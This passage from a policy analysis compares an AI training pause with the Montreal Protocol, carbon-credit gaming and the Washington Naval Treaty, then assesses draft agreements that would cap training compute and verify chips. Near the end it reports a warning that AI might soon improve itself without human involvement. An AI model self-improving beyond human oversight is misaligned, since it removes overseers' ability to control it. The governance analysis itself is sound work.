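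Measurements from stations closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, narrowed the search. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined them with weather models that simulate how pollution travels. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains the method and reports that emissions from eastern China rose by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The official scientific review, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), attributes 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, plus or minus 40 percentage points. Few other regions have stations downwind of their industry, so nobody knows where the rest came from.

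| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Emissions begin to rise |
| May 2018 | Montzka and colleagues publish their findings |
| July 2018 | The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, names Chinese foam companies |
| August–October 2018 | China inspects 1,172 companies |
| May 2019 | Rigby and colleagues trace much of the increase to eastern China |
| June–August 2019 | China carries out a second national campaign |
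| 2019 | Global emissions fall by 18,000 tonnes, back to the level of 2008–12 |

The breach went on for about five years before scientists made it public, and emissions fell roughly a year after that. Under the cartel formula, later punishment does little to deter a cheater who can keep the profits for six years.

EIA's investigators had bought samples online and found CFC-11 in the chemical mixtures that foam makers use. EIA blamed rising HCFC prices. China began phasing out HCFC-141b, the legal foaming agent, in 2013, just after stricter fire and energy standards for buildings. The price of HCFCs rose, which made the banned CFC-11 more profitable to use, and some manufacturers went back to it.

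According to Yang, the authorities missed it because the foam industry had many small firms, and inspectors had neither the equipment nor the procedures to test their mixtures. Close supervision covered about 50 registered producers of ozone-depleting chemicals. Little of the closure money had reached the small firms either. Zhao and Ortolano found that in the 1990s more than 1,000 small foam makers received nothing from the Fund, and many did not know about the money or the rules.

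At first, Chinese delegates called the EIA report baseless. A few months later they acknowledged that the country's monitoring was extremely weak, and the government introduced test equipment, rewards for informants and, in 2024, higher penalties. The first campaign uncovered two production sites with 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11, less than 0.5 per cent of the increase in yearly emissions from eastern China. Most of the producers probably stopped or hid their operations before inspectors reached them. Yang credits the campaigns with the fall in emissions. The timing supports that, but the seizures were far too small to account for the fall.

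Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the breach released 120,000–440,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and will delay the recovery of the global ozone layer by 5 to 16 months. The treaty could survive a slow response because the damage built up slowly. China also had little to lose by correcting the breach. The offenders were small private firms, much like the owners of the induction furnaces, and the government avoided any formal penalty.

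### Credits that paid for more pollution

The treaty's members paid factories to stop production. A separate United Nations scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, paid factories in developing countries to cut greenhouse gases, and one kind of project went badly wrong. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics, also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Owners could earn carbon credits by burning the HFC-23 and sell the credits to companies in rich countries.

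The scheme counted each tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a typical plant made around 30 kilograms of it for every tonne of HCFC-22. Each tonne of HCFC-22 could therefore bring 351 credits. Suppose a credit sold for $10, and a tonne of HCFC-22 cost $1,400 to make and sold for $1,500. For each tonne, the plant would make $100 from the product and $3,510 from burning the waste gas, minus the small cost of burning it. The owner could profit by making HCFC-22 that nobody wanted, or by running the process so that it produced more waste.

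The scheme tried to prevent this by limiting credits to existing plants and their past output, but the incentive remained below those limits. Yang, citing the climate researcher Lambert Schneider, writes that the credits led producers to make HFC-23 so that they could burn it.

Some companies benefited from both kinds of payment. SRF, one of the four Indian firms paid to stop making CFCs, also ran an HFC-23 project whose participants included Barclays and Goldman Sachs, according to the project's monitoring report (SRF 2008). The World Bank, which managed the CFC closures, also ran a facility through which two Chinese manufacturers sold their credits, ChinaCSR reported.

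Later agreements closed some of these gaps. In 2013 the Multilateral Fund promised China up to $385 million to end HCFC production for uses that release the gas. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) says China would also retire idle capacity, and according to IISD (2013), plants that took the money could not switch to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals. But new HCFC-22 factories can open to supply that market, and Inside Climate News (2021) quotes experts who expect the factories' waste gas to be hard to monitor.

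### Paying for idle fabs and data centres

Nvidia's gross profit in the quarter to October 2026 was about $87 billion, or $950 million a day. All the money the Multilateral Fund approved in its first 13 years would replace about a day and a half of that profit, ignoring inflation. Governments could not plausibly buy out the whole chip supply chain.

Governments might not need to pay every chipmaker to stop. The Montreal Protocol required companies in rich countries to stop producing CFCs and reserved its money for countries that might otherwise have stayed out. A pause could similarly impose limits on American and Taiwanese companies and offer payments to governments that would have to give up planned fabs. A given sum would also stop more plants if construction had not begun, since an owner who has not yet spent the money loses only the expected profit.

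Any payment needs a baseline, and its date matters a great deal. China's use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by about 12 per cent a year after 1986, so its 1995–97 baseline was roughly three times what a 1986 baseline would have been. Much of that growth met ordinary demand for refrigerators, which the grace period was meant to allow. But Chinese ministries also had a reason to overstate consumption, because a higher figure could bring them more money.

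The problem is much worse for AI chips because the computing power sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. A baseline set two years after the talks began could be more than six times the size of one set at the start. Negotiators would need to use audited figures from before the talks. They could also copy the treaty's clause on half-built plants and count a fab only if its owner had contracted and paid for its main tools by the date of those figures. TSMC's second Arizona fab would count under this rule, but its possible sites in Texas would not.

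Without a cut-off date, no single rate of payment would work well. The invented chip costs $40,000 with its share of the server and network. Over four years, that comes to $1.35 an hour, of which $1.01 is the loan and $0.34 is for the owner's own $12,000. If the chip rents for $2 an hour and uses $0.11 of electricity, the owner will want at least $1.89 an hour to switch it off. At that rate, anyone could buy a new chip, never plug it in and make a profit of $0.54 an hour, much as the HCFC-22 makers produced something only to be paid for getting rid of it. If the pause had already pushed rents down to $1.33, an owner would accept $1.22, which is less than the chip costs to own, so the incentive to buy chips for the payment would disappear.

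Another safeguard comes from China's closure auctions, in which owners bid per kilogram of "ozone depletion potential", a measure that adjusts each chemical for the damage it does. Payments to data-centre owners would similarly need to be based on computing power in recent use, as would a rule for replacing old chips. Spreading the payments over the pause, with an audit before each one, would give owners something to lose by cheating, as India's yearly instalments did.

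Scientists could detect CFC-11 emissions without any country's permission, because gas from any factory mixes into the air that stations in Hawaii, South Korea and Japan can sample. AI training has no close equivalent. Satellite images can show large buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity records can show when a site is running, but neither can distinguish training from inference. Only inspection at the data centres could do that.

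The nearest equivalent to the scientists' calculation would be a count of chips based on the supply chain. A few factories make advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory and the packages that join them. Inspectors could add up those factories' shipments, subtract the chips that owners had registered or scrapped, and investigate the difference. Like the CFC-11 estimates, the result would be uncertain, because old foam in buildings and chips in warehouses are both hard to count.

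The installed stock of AI compute equals about 4.9 quarters of current sales, so if inspectors could not account for even 3 per cent of it, the missing chips would amount to nearly two weeks of world output. At Nvidia's current sales, those chips would be worth about $17 billion and could equip a half-gigawatt data centre, around half the size of Colossus 2. Inspectors would have to find them within months, because a developer could finish a large training run in far less than the five years it took to detect the CFC-11.

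## Warships: the Washington Naval Treaty and ships already under construction

Oil producers and memory-chip makers get higher prices when they limit production, and some CFC makers received money to stop. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy had neither incentive when they agreed to stop building battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They were military rivals, and the United States and Japan had large ships half-built. The treaty lasted until the end of 1936, which makes it one of the closest precedents for a pause among governments that fear one another.

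### What the treaty required

The treaty mainly restricted capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), the largest warships of the time. Its text (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) capped each navy's total capital ship tonnage: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. This gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could begin building a capital ship for ten years from 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened. After that, a country could replace a ship once it was 20 years old, but no new one could exceed 35,000 tons.

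Owners had to dispose of the surplus ships in two stages. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, they had to make each ship unfit for war by removing its guns, ammunition and aiming instruments, and either its side armour or its engines. Within 18 months they had to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. Time reported that the US Navy met the deadline, and named 24 ships the Navy had scrapped and sold, ten of them unfinished.

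The treaty had no inspectors, but governments had to tell one another when they began and completed a replacement ship, and how large it was. That was probably enough for battleships, which took years to build in yards that foreigners could watch. Members also could not transfer warships to other navies or build ships over the size limits for outsiders. An AI pause would need similar rules to stop members from selling training clusters to countries that had not signed.

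### What each navy gave up

In 1921 the United States had 15 capital ships under construction, some of them more than 80 per cent complete. It had spent over $330 million on them, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), which prints the conference's opening speeches. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, offered to scrap them all. He asked Britain to give up four ships that it had spent money on but not started building, and Japan to give up seven, including two for which it had only collected materials. Under his proposal, all three countries would also scrap older ships.

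| American proposal, November 1921 | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships to abandon | 15 (618,000 tons) | 4 (172,000 tons) | 7 (289,100 tons) |
| Older ships to scrap | 15 (227,740 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) |
| Total given up | 845,740 tons | 583,375 tons | 448,928 tons |
| Fleet left | 500,650 tons | 604,450 tons | 299,700 tons |
| Fleet left, plus the new ships if finished | 1,118,650 tons | 776,450 tons | 588,800 tons |

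The last two rows help explain why Britain and Japan were interested in the treaty. If all three countries had finished their new ships, Britain's modern fleet would have been 69 per cent of the size of the American one, and Japan's 53 per cent. The treaty's ceilings gave Britain equality and Japan 60 per cent. The United States gave up the most new ships because it was building the most, and those unfinished ships were also its strongest leverage in the negotiations.

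Japan refused to scrap the Mutsu, which was nearly complete. The final treaty allowed five more battleships than Hughes's plan, and Navy General Board, a naval history site, traces all five to this dispute. Japan kept the Mutsu, the United States finished two of its 15 ships, and Britain built two new ones. Each country scrapped older ships in exchange. Negotiators of an AI pause should expect a similar argument over any data centre or training run that is almost finished when talks begin, and claims for compensation from the other parties.

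### Why governments accepted the losses

A chipmaker decides whether to finish a fab by comparing the remaining cost with what the fab will earn. A battleship earns nothing, and its value depends mainly on what rivals have. If Britain and Japan stopped building, the United States would gain little by finishing its own ships, however much it had already spent. If the 15 ships were half-finished on average, completing them would have cost about $330 million more. Each would then have needed a crew of more than 1,000 for perhaps 20 years.

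Hughes told the conference that every ship completed would lead other countries to build rivals to it. The US Navy's General Board, senior officers who advised on shipbuilding, wanted to keep building anyway. According to an account from Kansas State University, the board proposed limits of a million tons each for the Americans and British and 600,000 for the Japanese. This was the treaty's 5:5:3 ratio at almost twice the tonnage. Hughes chose to stop at once, which gave the United States the same relative strength for much less money.

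Britain and Japan also had good reason to save money. Britain's debt rose from about a quarter of its national income in 1914 to nearly six times that share in 1919, and steel cost three and a half times as much. In Japan, moderates feared that a naval race would burden the economy, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation, also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet, the main threat to Japan in the Pacific.

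In terms of the cartel formula, a navy saved so much when its rivals held back that it could prefer the treaty even if it thought war unlikely. AI developers would save less from a pause, because a new model brings in revenue as well as matching a rival's. The naval case is therefore a better guide to government-funded training, or to developers that lose money on each new model.

### Reused hulls and a rush into cruisers

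The treaty let each country convert two of its condemned ships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, above the usual carrier limit of 27,000. The United States converted the Lexington and the Saratoga, and Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018). The conversions saved part of the money already spent, and the carriers became far more important than the delegates had expected. The treaty classed all existing carriers as experimental, but in 1941 the Akagi and the Kaga were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor and disabled much of the American battleship fleet.

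Navies also shifted construction to cruisers, which were smaller and faster than battleships. Hughes had proposed a ceiling on the combined tonnage of cruisers and destroyers, but Britain would not accept a limit on cruisers while other countries kept their submarines. The final treaty therefore capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. Navies began building cruisers to those maximums. In 1927 Time described the result as a new type of "super-cruiser" costing about $10 million. Britain had 14, Japan four, France three and Italy two, and the United States was building two.

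At 10,000 tons each, those 25 cruisers came to 250,000 tons, less than a quarter of the tonnage of the new capital ships in Hughes's plan. The treaty moved some of the race into cruisers but still reduced it a great deal. A cap on the size of AI training runs would probably have a similar effect, with developers training many models just below the limit.

Closing the gap took eight years. A conference on cruisers failed at Geneva in 1927, after which British and American relations reached their lowest point of the period, according to Hall (1982). The United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines in London in 1930. The same agreement extended the halt in building capital ships to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). By the figures in *Naval Conference*, a newspaper report from April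 1930, the extension postponed 32 replacement ships that the five countries could otherwise have begun.

### Japan's notice and the end of the limits

Many Japanese officers had resented the 60 per cent ratio from the start, and by the 1930s they had the upper hand in Tokyo. Japan asked for equality, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would end the treaty. Any member could do this, but the treaty then stayed in force for two more years before ending for everyone. This gave the other countries time to prepare, whereas the UAE gave other oil producers three days' notice.

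Britain began two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. The first entered service in October 1940, so even a country that restarted at once had to wait almost four years for a new battleship. In late 1937 Japan laid down the Yamato, which was far above the old size limit, and kept its dimensions secret.

Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty in 1936. It cut the largest permitted gun from 16 inches to 14, but the limit would return to 16 if any of the five Washington members did not accept the change by April 1937. Japan did not accept, so the limit rose. An AI agreement could similarly include a training cap that rises automatically if a named country refuses to join. The members would not have to renegotiate, but a country that wanted a higher cap would have a reason to refuse.

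### What happened to the shipyards

The treaty took away much of the shipyards' work, though it did not limit the yards themselves. *Planning and Profits* (Miller 2015), a history of Britain's naval arms industry, reports that the value of the navy's outstanding orders in British yards fell from nearly £12 million to £721,000 within six months of the signing. The yards could build merchant ships, but demand for those was weak too. Merchant ships also did not need armour plate or gun mountings, the huge turning structures that carry a battleship's guns. By 1925 Vickers was the only British company that could still make the mountings.

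The Admiralty, which ran the navy, wanted to keep some of this plant ready for another war. In 1925 it secretly agreed to pay armour makers extra on small orders to cover the cost of idle equipment. The Treasury protested when auditors found out, and the scheme collapsed after the makers received £60,000 in 1929 without any order for armour. From 1926 the warship builders secretly shared out destroyer contracts among themselves at agreed prices. The cartel lasted beyond the slump, and its members made profits of about 35 per cent on one class of small warship ordered during rearmament.

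In 1930 British shipbuilders began to close their own surplus yards. Forty-six firms backed National Shipbuilders Security, a company that bought yards, dismantled them and sold the land with a ban on shipbuilding there, typically for 40 years. Its members paid 1 per cent of the price of every ship they sold, and the Bank of England arranged £1 million in loan guarantees. China's polysilicon makers planned a similar scheme in 2025, but the British firms carried theirs out and closed yards.

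Their first large purchase was William Beardmore's yard at Dalmuir, near Glasgow. According to Grace's Guide, it was perhaps the most modern yard in Britain when it opened in 1906. The company paid £209,000 for it, about seven times its scrap value, largely because a buyer could have reopened the yard after a bankruptcy. Within about 18 months the company had closed 82 building berths. By 1938 it had removed around a third of the industry's capacity, mostly in merchant yards.

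Members of Parliament worried that Britain would need the yards again. In June 1934 Walter Runciman, the minister responsible for trade, passed on the company's assurance that it would never use the restrictions to hold back output in a national emergency. According to Hansard (1934), the record of parliamentary debates, he also said that only 5 per cent of berths had been in use the year before, compared with 27 per cent when he spoke. The promise would have done little for a yard that had lost its cranes and workers, since lifting a legal ban would not bring them back.

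### What the closures did to rearmament

Shortages slowed Britain's rearmament. The Admiralty had to change the design of its Fiji-class cruisers because it could not get enough gun mountings, and in 1938 shipyards warned that they lacked the armour plate to complete vessels. In 1937 officials expected delays at Beardmore's surviving gun works, which had a quarter of all gun orders, to set the programme back by at least six months. Sir James Lithgow, the chairman of National Shipbuilders Security, controlled the works by then and was spending £2 million to expand it.

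These were mostly shortages of guns and armour, which the yard closures did not cause. *Warship Building on the Clyde* (Peebles, 1986) blames the warship builders' financial troubles mainly on the lack of naval orders, and notes that Beardmore was the only one on the Clyde to fail. Miller concludes that British warships cost more and took longer than necessary, but he blames the Cabinet for ignoring advice to expand capacity at the bottlenecks sooner. New battleships did not take noticeably longer to build than before the halt. One ordered in 1922 would also have occupied a yard for about four years. The shortages limited how many ships Britain could build at once.

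The closures probably did more harm to merchant shipbuilding, which Britain also needed once the war began. But many of the yards were bankrupt or close to it, and some would have shut anyway. Britain could have cheaply kept the small amount of specialised plant that no merchant customer would pay for. The £60,000 paid to the armour makers in 1929 was a thirtieth of what Lithgow was spending on one gun works in 1937, although the two sums covered different plant.

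### Idle or dismantled capacity

Members of an AI pause would face the same choice between keeping unused capacity ready and getting rid of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country needs 6 months to restart idle capacity and produce something useful, but 48 months to rebuild capacity it has dismantled. If one country breaks the agreement, the other finds out after 4 months and starts work the same day.

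| Country that breaks out has | Country that complied has | Breakout succeeds in | Other country catches up in | Warning before the breakout succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity | Idle capacity | Month 6 | Month 10 | 2 months |
| Dismantled capacity | Dismantled capacity | Month 48 | Month 52 | 44 months |
| Idle capacity | Dismantled capacity | Month 6 | Month 52 | 2 months |
| Dismantled capacity | Idle capacity | Month 48 | Month 10 | 44 months |

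Whether both countries idle their capacity or both dismantle it, the one that cheats gets a four-month lead. Dismantling makes the agreement firmer because it gives the other side 44 months of warning instead of two, which is enough time for talks, sanctions or rebuilding. But a country that dismantles while its rival only pretends to will be almost four years behind. Each country would therefore like its rivals to dismantle while it keeps its own capacity idle, and none will want to dismantle first.

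The Washington Treaty had navies disable ships before destroying them. No navy had to break up its surplus ships until every navy had removed the guns from its own, so none was exposed for long. Data centres could follow a similar order. Owners might first remove the fast network links that large pretraining runs need, then destroy or retire surplus chips only after inspectors had checked every site. Chips without those links could still serve users. Reinforcement learning needs the links less, so the first stage would not stop all training.

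Battleships were also much harder to hide than chips. A developer could claim to have destroyed thousands of chips and keep them in a warehouse, which a navy could not easily do with a 30,000-ton ship. The less certain the count of chips, the more dangerous it is for an honest party to destroy its own, because a rival's hidden stock would put the honest party in the third row of the table.

A pause limited to training would leave most chips running inference. Switching them back to training would be even easier than restarting idle chips, so other members would have little time to respond. The treaty left British armour makers short of work because they had no other customers, but chip factories would still have orders for inference chips, phones and servers. If demand fell, the plants most likely to close for good would be those with the narrowest market, such as packaging lines built for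 AI chips. A government worried about a breakout could pay to maintain a few of those lines, idle and under inspection, much as the Admiralty tried to do with armour. Other members would want the same right, and each idle line would shorten the time needed to resume the race.

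## Draft agreements to cap training: what each would do to chips and fabs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the fullest draft of an AI treaty. It would let owners keep their chips and fabs, and rely on inspectors to stop anyone from using them for large training runs. The Washington Treaty, by contrast, made navies destroy ships they had already paid for. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until researchers know how to control it. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

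### What the MIRI draft would limit

The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto, and a technical body would carry out inspections. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a new model. Anyone using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could keep running existing models but use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

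These limits are low. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 companies had trained 50 to 100 models above the cap. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, the largest permitted run would cost about $560,000.

Scher and colleagues set the cap low partly because algorithms keep improving. Each year, developers need about a third as much compute as the year before to reach a given level of ability. At that pace, 10²⁴ operations five years from now would achieve what takes 243 times as many today. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train.

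Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making work in this field illegal would cut it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, even the higher figure would give only a 1.7-fold gain over five years. But he also cites evidence that researchers developed around half the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Inspectors could not find every cluster that small. They would have a better chance of catching the larger tests that show whether a method works at scale, but negotiators should still expect to lower the cap over time.

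Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Large data centres could keep their locations and owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which would stop owners from trading them in for new ones the way Chinese steelmakers traded in idle mills.

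Inspectors would also follow new chips from the fab to the data centre, and a plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could not sell chips or chipmaking tools to non-members, which would give other countries a reason to join. The United States and China could agree to limit yearly chip production, allowing enough to replace old chips and expand modestly.

A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to race would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear treaty, and suggest stronger options. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country shut down the other's clusters, or chips could need a licence that several governments must keep renewing.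 Either option would reduce the gain from breaking the agreement, but it would also give a rival power over services a country's economy uses. Governments would find that harder to accept as businesses came to depend on AI.

### Counting chips and telling training from inference

Inspectors would easily find the largest clusters, because they occupy huge buildings and use as much electricity as a small city. Scher and colleagues are less sure that inspectors could find clusters of around 1,000 chips, and think finding those below 100 may be quite difficult. The next table lists these judgments with the time a cluster would need to reach the cap, or a hundred times the cap, based on their figures for chip speed.

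| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Very good |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Good |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Poor |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Poor, but the cluster is legal |

A hidden cluster of a few hundred chips could exceed the cap, but it would need years to complete a training run a hundred times larger than the cap. Larger hidden clusters are more dangerous. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them in one place could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days.

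The draft's timetable also looks optimistic. Its main text gives members 120 days to register and gather every cluster above the limit, but the estimate in an appendix for the smallest ones is two years. The delay is less serious because a few large sites hold most of the world's computing power.

Counting chips in a known data centre is fairly simple. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start at once by visiting sites and installing cameras, if governments let them in. Telling what the chips are doing is harder. The method they consider most promising is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger flow of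 data that chips exchange during a big training run.

However, 128 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ cap on their own in about three months, and could use up the allowance for further training of an existing model in nine days. The method would therefore stop very large runs but would not enforce the cap. It also does little against reinforcement learning, which depends less on fast links. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that researchers at Google DeepMind have trained large models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between sites.

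Inspectors would need other checks, such as repeating a sample of the declared work on a computer both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test a tamper-proof monitoring device for existing chips in under two years, but that most methods need years of research. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, though their wages would be trivial beside the cost of the chips. The larger risk for owners is a clause in the MIRI draft requiring them to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify, so they can count on income from inference only if the monitoring works.

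### A training cap with fabs running

The MIRI draft would stop most frontier research as well as the largest runs, so it would free nearly all the compute that developers use to build new models. If that is half of their compute, capacity for serving users would double. If rent is inversely proportional to capacity, the hypothetical chip that rents for $2 an hour would then rent for $1, slightly less than the $1.12 its owner needs to cover the loan and electricity. Another year of deliveries at the present rate would lower the rent to about $0.55 unless demand grew.

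Developers and their investors would lose the most, followed by cloud firms and their lenders. Nvidia could still sell chips, but the research ban also covers better AI chips and advances in making them, so customers would have no new chip to upgrade to. TSMC might have to stop developing A14, its next manufacturing process, even though phones would use it too. Owners of existing chips would gain something, because newer chips would not make theirs obsolete, though theirs would still wear out.

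Most owners would have a weak claim to compensation under American law, which rarely requires payment when a rule lets people keep their property and some profitable use of it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could gather chips into monitored sites by using its power to take private property for public purposes, with payment. Governments could also buy chips or offer owners cheap electricity.

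The optional limit on production would cost chipmakers far more. The installed stock is about 4.9 times the latest quarter's sales, so replacing all of it every five years would take about 25 per cent of present output. If the two governments also let the stock grow by 10 per cent a year, replacement and growth together would take 37 per cent, and the other 63 per cent of AI chip production would have no permitted buyers.

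### A freeze on new AI chips

Scher and colleagues mention halting production of new chips as a fallback if inspectors could not track them reliably. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a less drastic measure. Governments would license chipmakers and give each one a production quota, coordinated through an international agreement. The proposal is modeled on OPEC and on the limits that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets on the manufacture of controlled drugs. OPEC is a worrying precedent because its members exceeded their quotas for decades. The drug quotas are a better model because a single agency licenses each factory and can close it.

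Under a complete freeze, Nvidia would lose its main business, while TSMC could sell some of the freed capacity to makers of phones and servers. Memory companies could switch high-bandwidth memory (HBM) lines to ordinary memory, which would lower its price. Packaging lines built for AI chips would have few other uses.

A ban on chip deliveries would also cost suppliers some of their contractual protection, because supply contracts often excuse both sides when a government order makes delivery illegal. Nvidia might therefore avoid part of its $390 billion in commitments, leaving the loss with the companies that had expanded for it. A training cap would not excuse Nvidia on those grounds, because the chips would still be legal.

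American suppliers might get nothing from the government either. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it took to support prices. But the court said a limit on production could cost growers just as much without being the same kind of taking.

Cloud firms and their lenders would be better off if governments added a freeze to a training cap. Without new deliveries, the rent in the example would stay at $1 instead of falling to $0.55, and growing demand could soon raise it above what the owner needs. Closing Chinese steel mills helped the owners of the remaining mills in the same way. A government seeking support for a cap could therefore turn to the companies that own the most chips, though Nvidia and its suppliers would oppose the freeze.

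### Dismantling advanced fabs

Some campaigners want governments to destroy AI chips and the factories that make them. They argue this would be simpler than monitoring every data centre, because nearly all advanced chips depend on TSMC, the Dutch toolmaker ASML and a few other companies in countries friendly to the United States. They also think consumers would lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have improved only slowly.

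Closing TSMC's most advanced lines would also cut the supply of chips for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, which are made on the same lines as AI chips. Governments would be asking Taiwan to give up its most valuable industry, which many Taiwanese see as a reason for other countries to defend the island. If the closures covered only the newest processes, the older Chinese fabs that make Huawei's Ascend chips could keep running. To stop production there, governments would have to close plants that make many other products.

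The campaigners propose that governments buy out the companies and pay generously for chips that owners hand in. Refunding TSMC's 2026 investment alone would cost $60–64 billion, more than 40 times what the Montreal Protocol's fund approved in its first 13 years.

| | Training cap, fabs running | Freeze on new AI chips | Advanced fabs dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|
| What loses its use | Fast networks between training chips, new chip designs | AI packaging lines, part of the HBM lines and fabs | Fabs, their tools and many suppliers |
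| Main losers | AI developers, cloud firms, lenders | Nvidia, packaging and memory firms | TSMC, ASML, Taiwan, makers of phones and computers |
| Likely claims | Moving costs, chips that owners must switch off | Cancelled contracts, mostly between companies | Full value of the plant and lost profits |
| Time to resume | Days or weeks | About half a year for the first new chips | Four to five years, or longer if toolmakers closed too |

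Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their draft leaves too much equipment in place. They accept that if governments dismantled both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. But they argue that strong monitoring and a readiness to act would be enough, and that the benefits of existing AI are worth keeping.

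An owner of 100,000 chips who expelled the inspectors could exceed the cap the same day and reach a hundred times the cap within two weeks. The draft allows members to respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes, but governments would have to decide on these within days. Dismantling the chips instead would leave an honest country exposed if its rival cheated, so governments are more likely to accept a cap. They would need to agree on their response before anyone broke it.

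### Why a later agreement would cost more

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could make restraint harder or impossible if governments waited. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, builds on its draft agreement and rates each development by how easily governments could reverse it. The ratings are his own judgment, since nobody has measured, for example, how many missing chips would be too many.

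| Development | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|
| Chips spread beyond what governments can track | Difficult to reverse |
| More countries learn to make advanced chips | Difficult to reverse |
| The economy comes to depend on AI | Difficult to reverse |
| AI companies gain political influence | Reversible |
| Developers find ways to train with less compute | Almost impossible to reverse |
| A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible to reverse |

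Large data centres still hold most AI computing power, which makes the chips easier to find. But Barnett points out that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. If inspectors always missed 1 per cent and the installed stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the missing chips would have more than six times as much computing power after two years. Governments might also hide chips before an agreement they expected. Barnett recommends steering small buyers towards renting from cloud companies, which would slow the spread of chips while still letting people use them.

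Investors have built data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, so restricting its development puts more money at risk each year. Barnett expects companies to use their growing wealth to lobby against restrictions. He calls their influence reversible, which may be too optimistic, given that Nvidia got the rule on its H20 chip changed in about three months.

A training cap would cost owners of existing equipment the most if a dangerous model existed. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but someone with a copy could run it on a few. The file is only about a terabyte, and no developer can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy, so inspectors would have to control inference as well as training. If they could not tell safe uses from dangerous ones, governments might have to switch off chips that were serving ordinary customers, and owners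 would lose the income that makes a training cap bearable.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much by themselves. That assumption has since weakened. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI might soon be able to build more powerful versions of itself without human involvement, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. If he is right, it may already be too late to cap only training and leave inference unrestricted.

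### The companies' own proposals

On the same day, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman wants the limits to rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, and he still thinks it is imperative to build smarter AI. A week later, he called for common limits on how fast AI can improve itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*).

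This plan would not require anyone to switch off chips or cancel fabs. A developer that reached the limit could train more models at that level or serve more users. As algorithms improved, developers would need less compute to reach a given limit. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cluster just large enough today would be three times as large as needed a year later. Some training equipment would gradually become surplus unless the limit rose.

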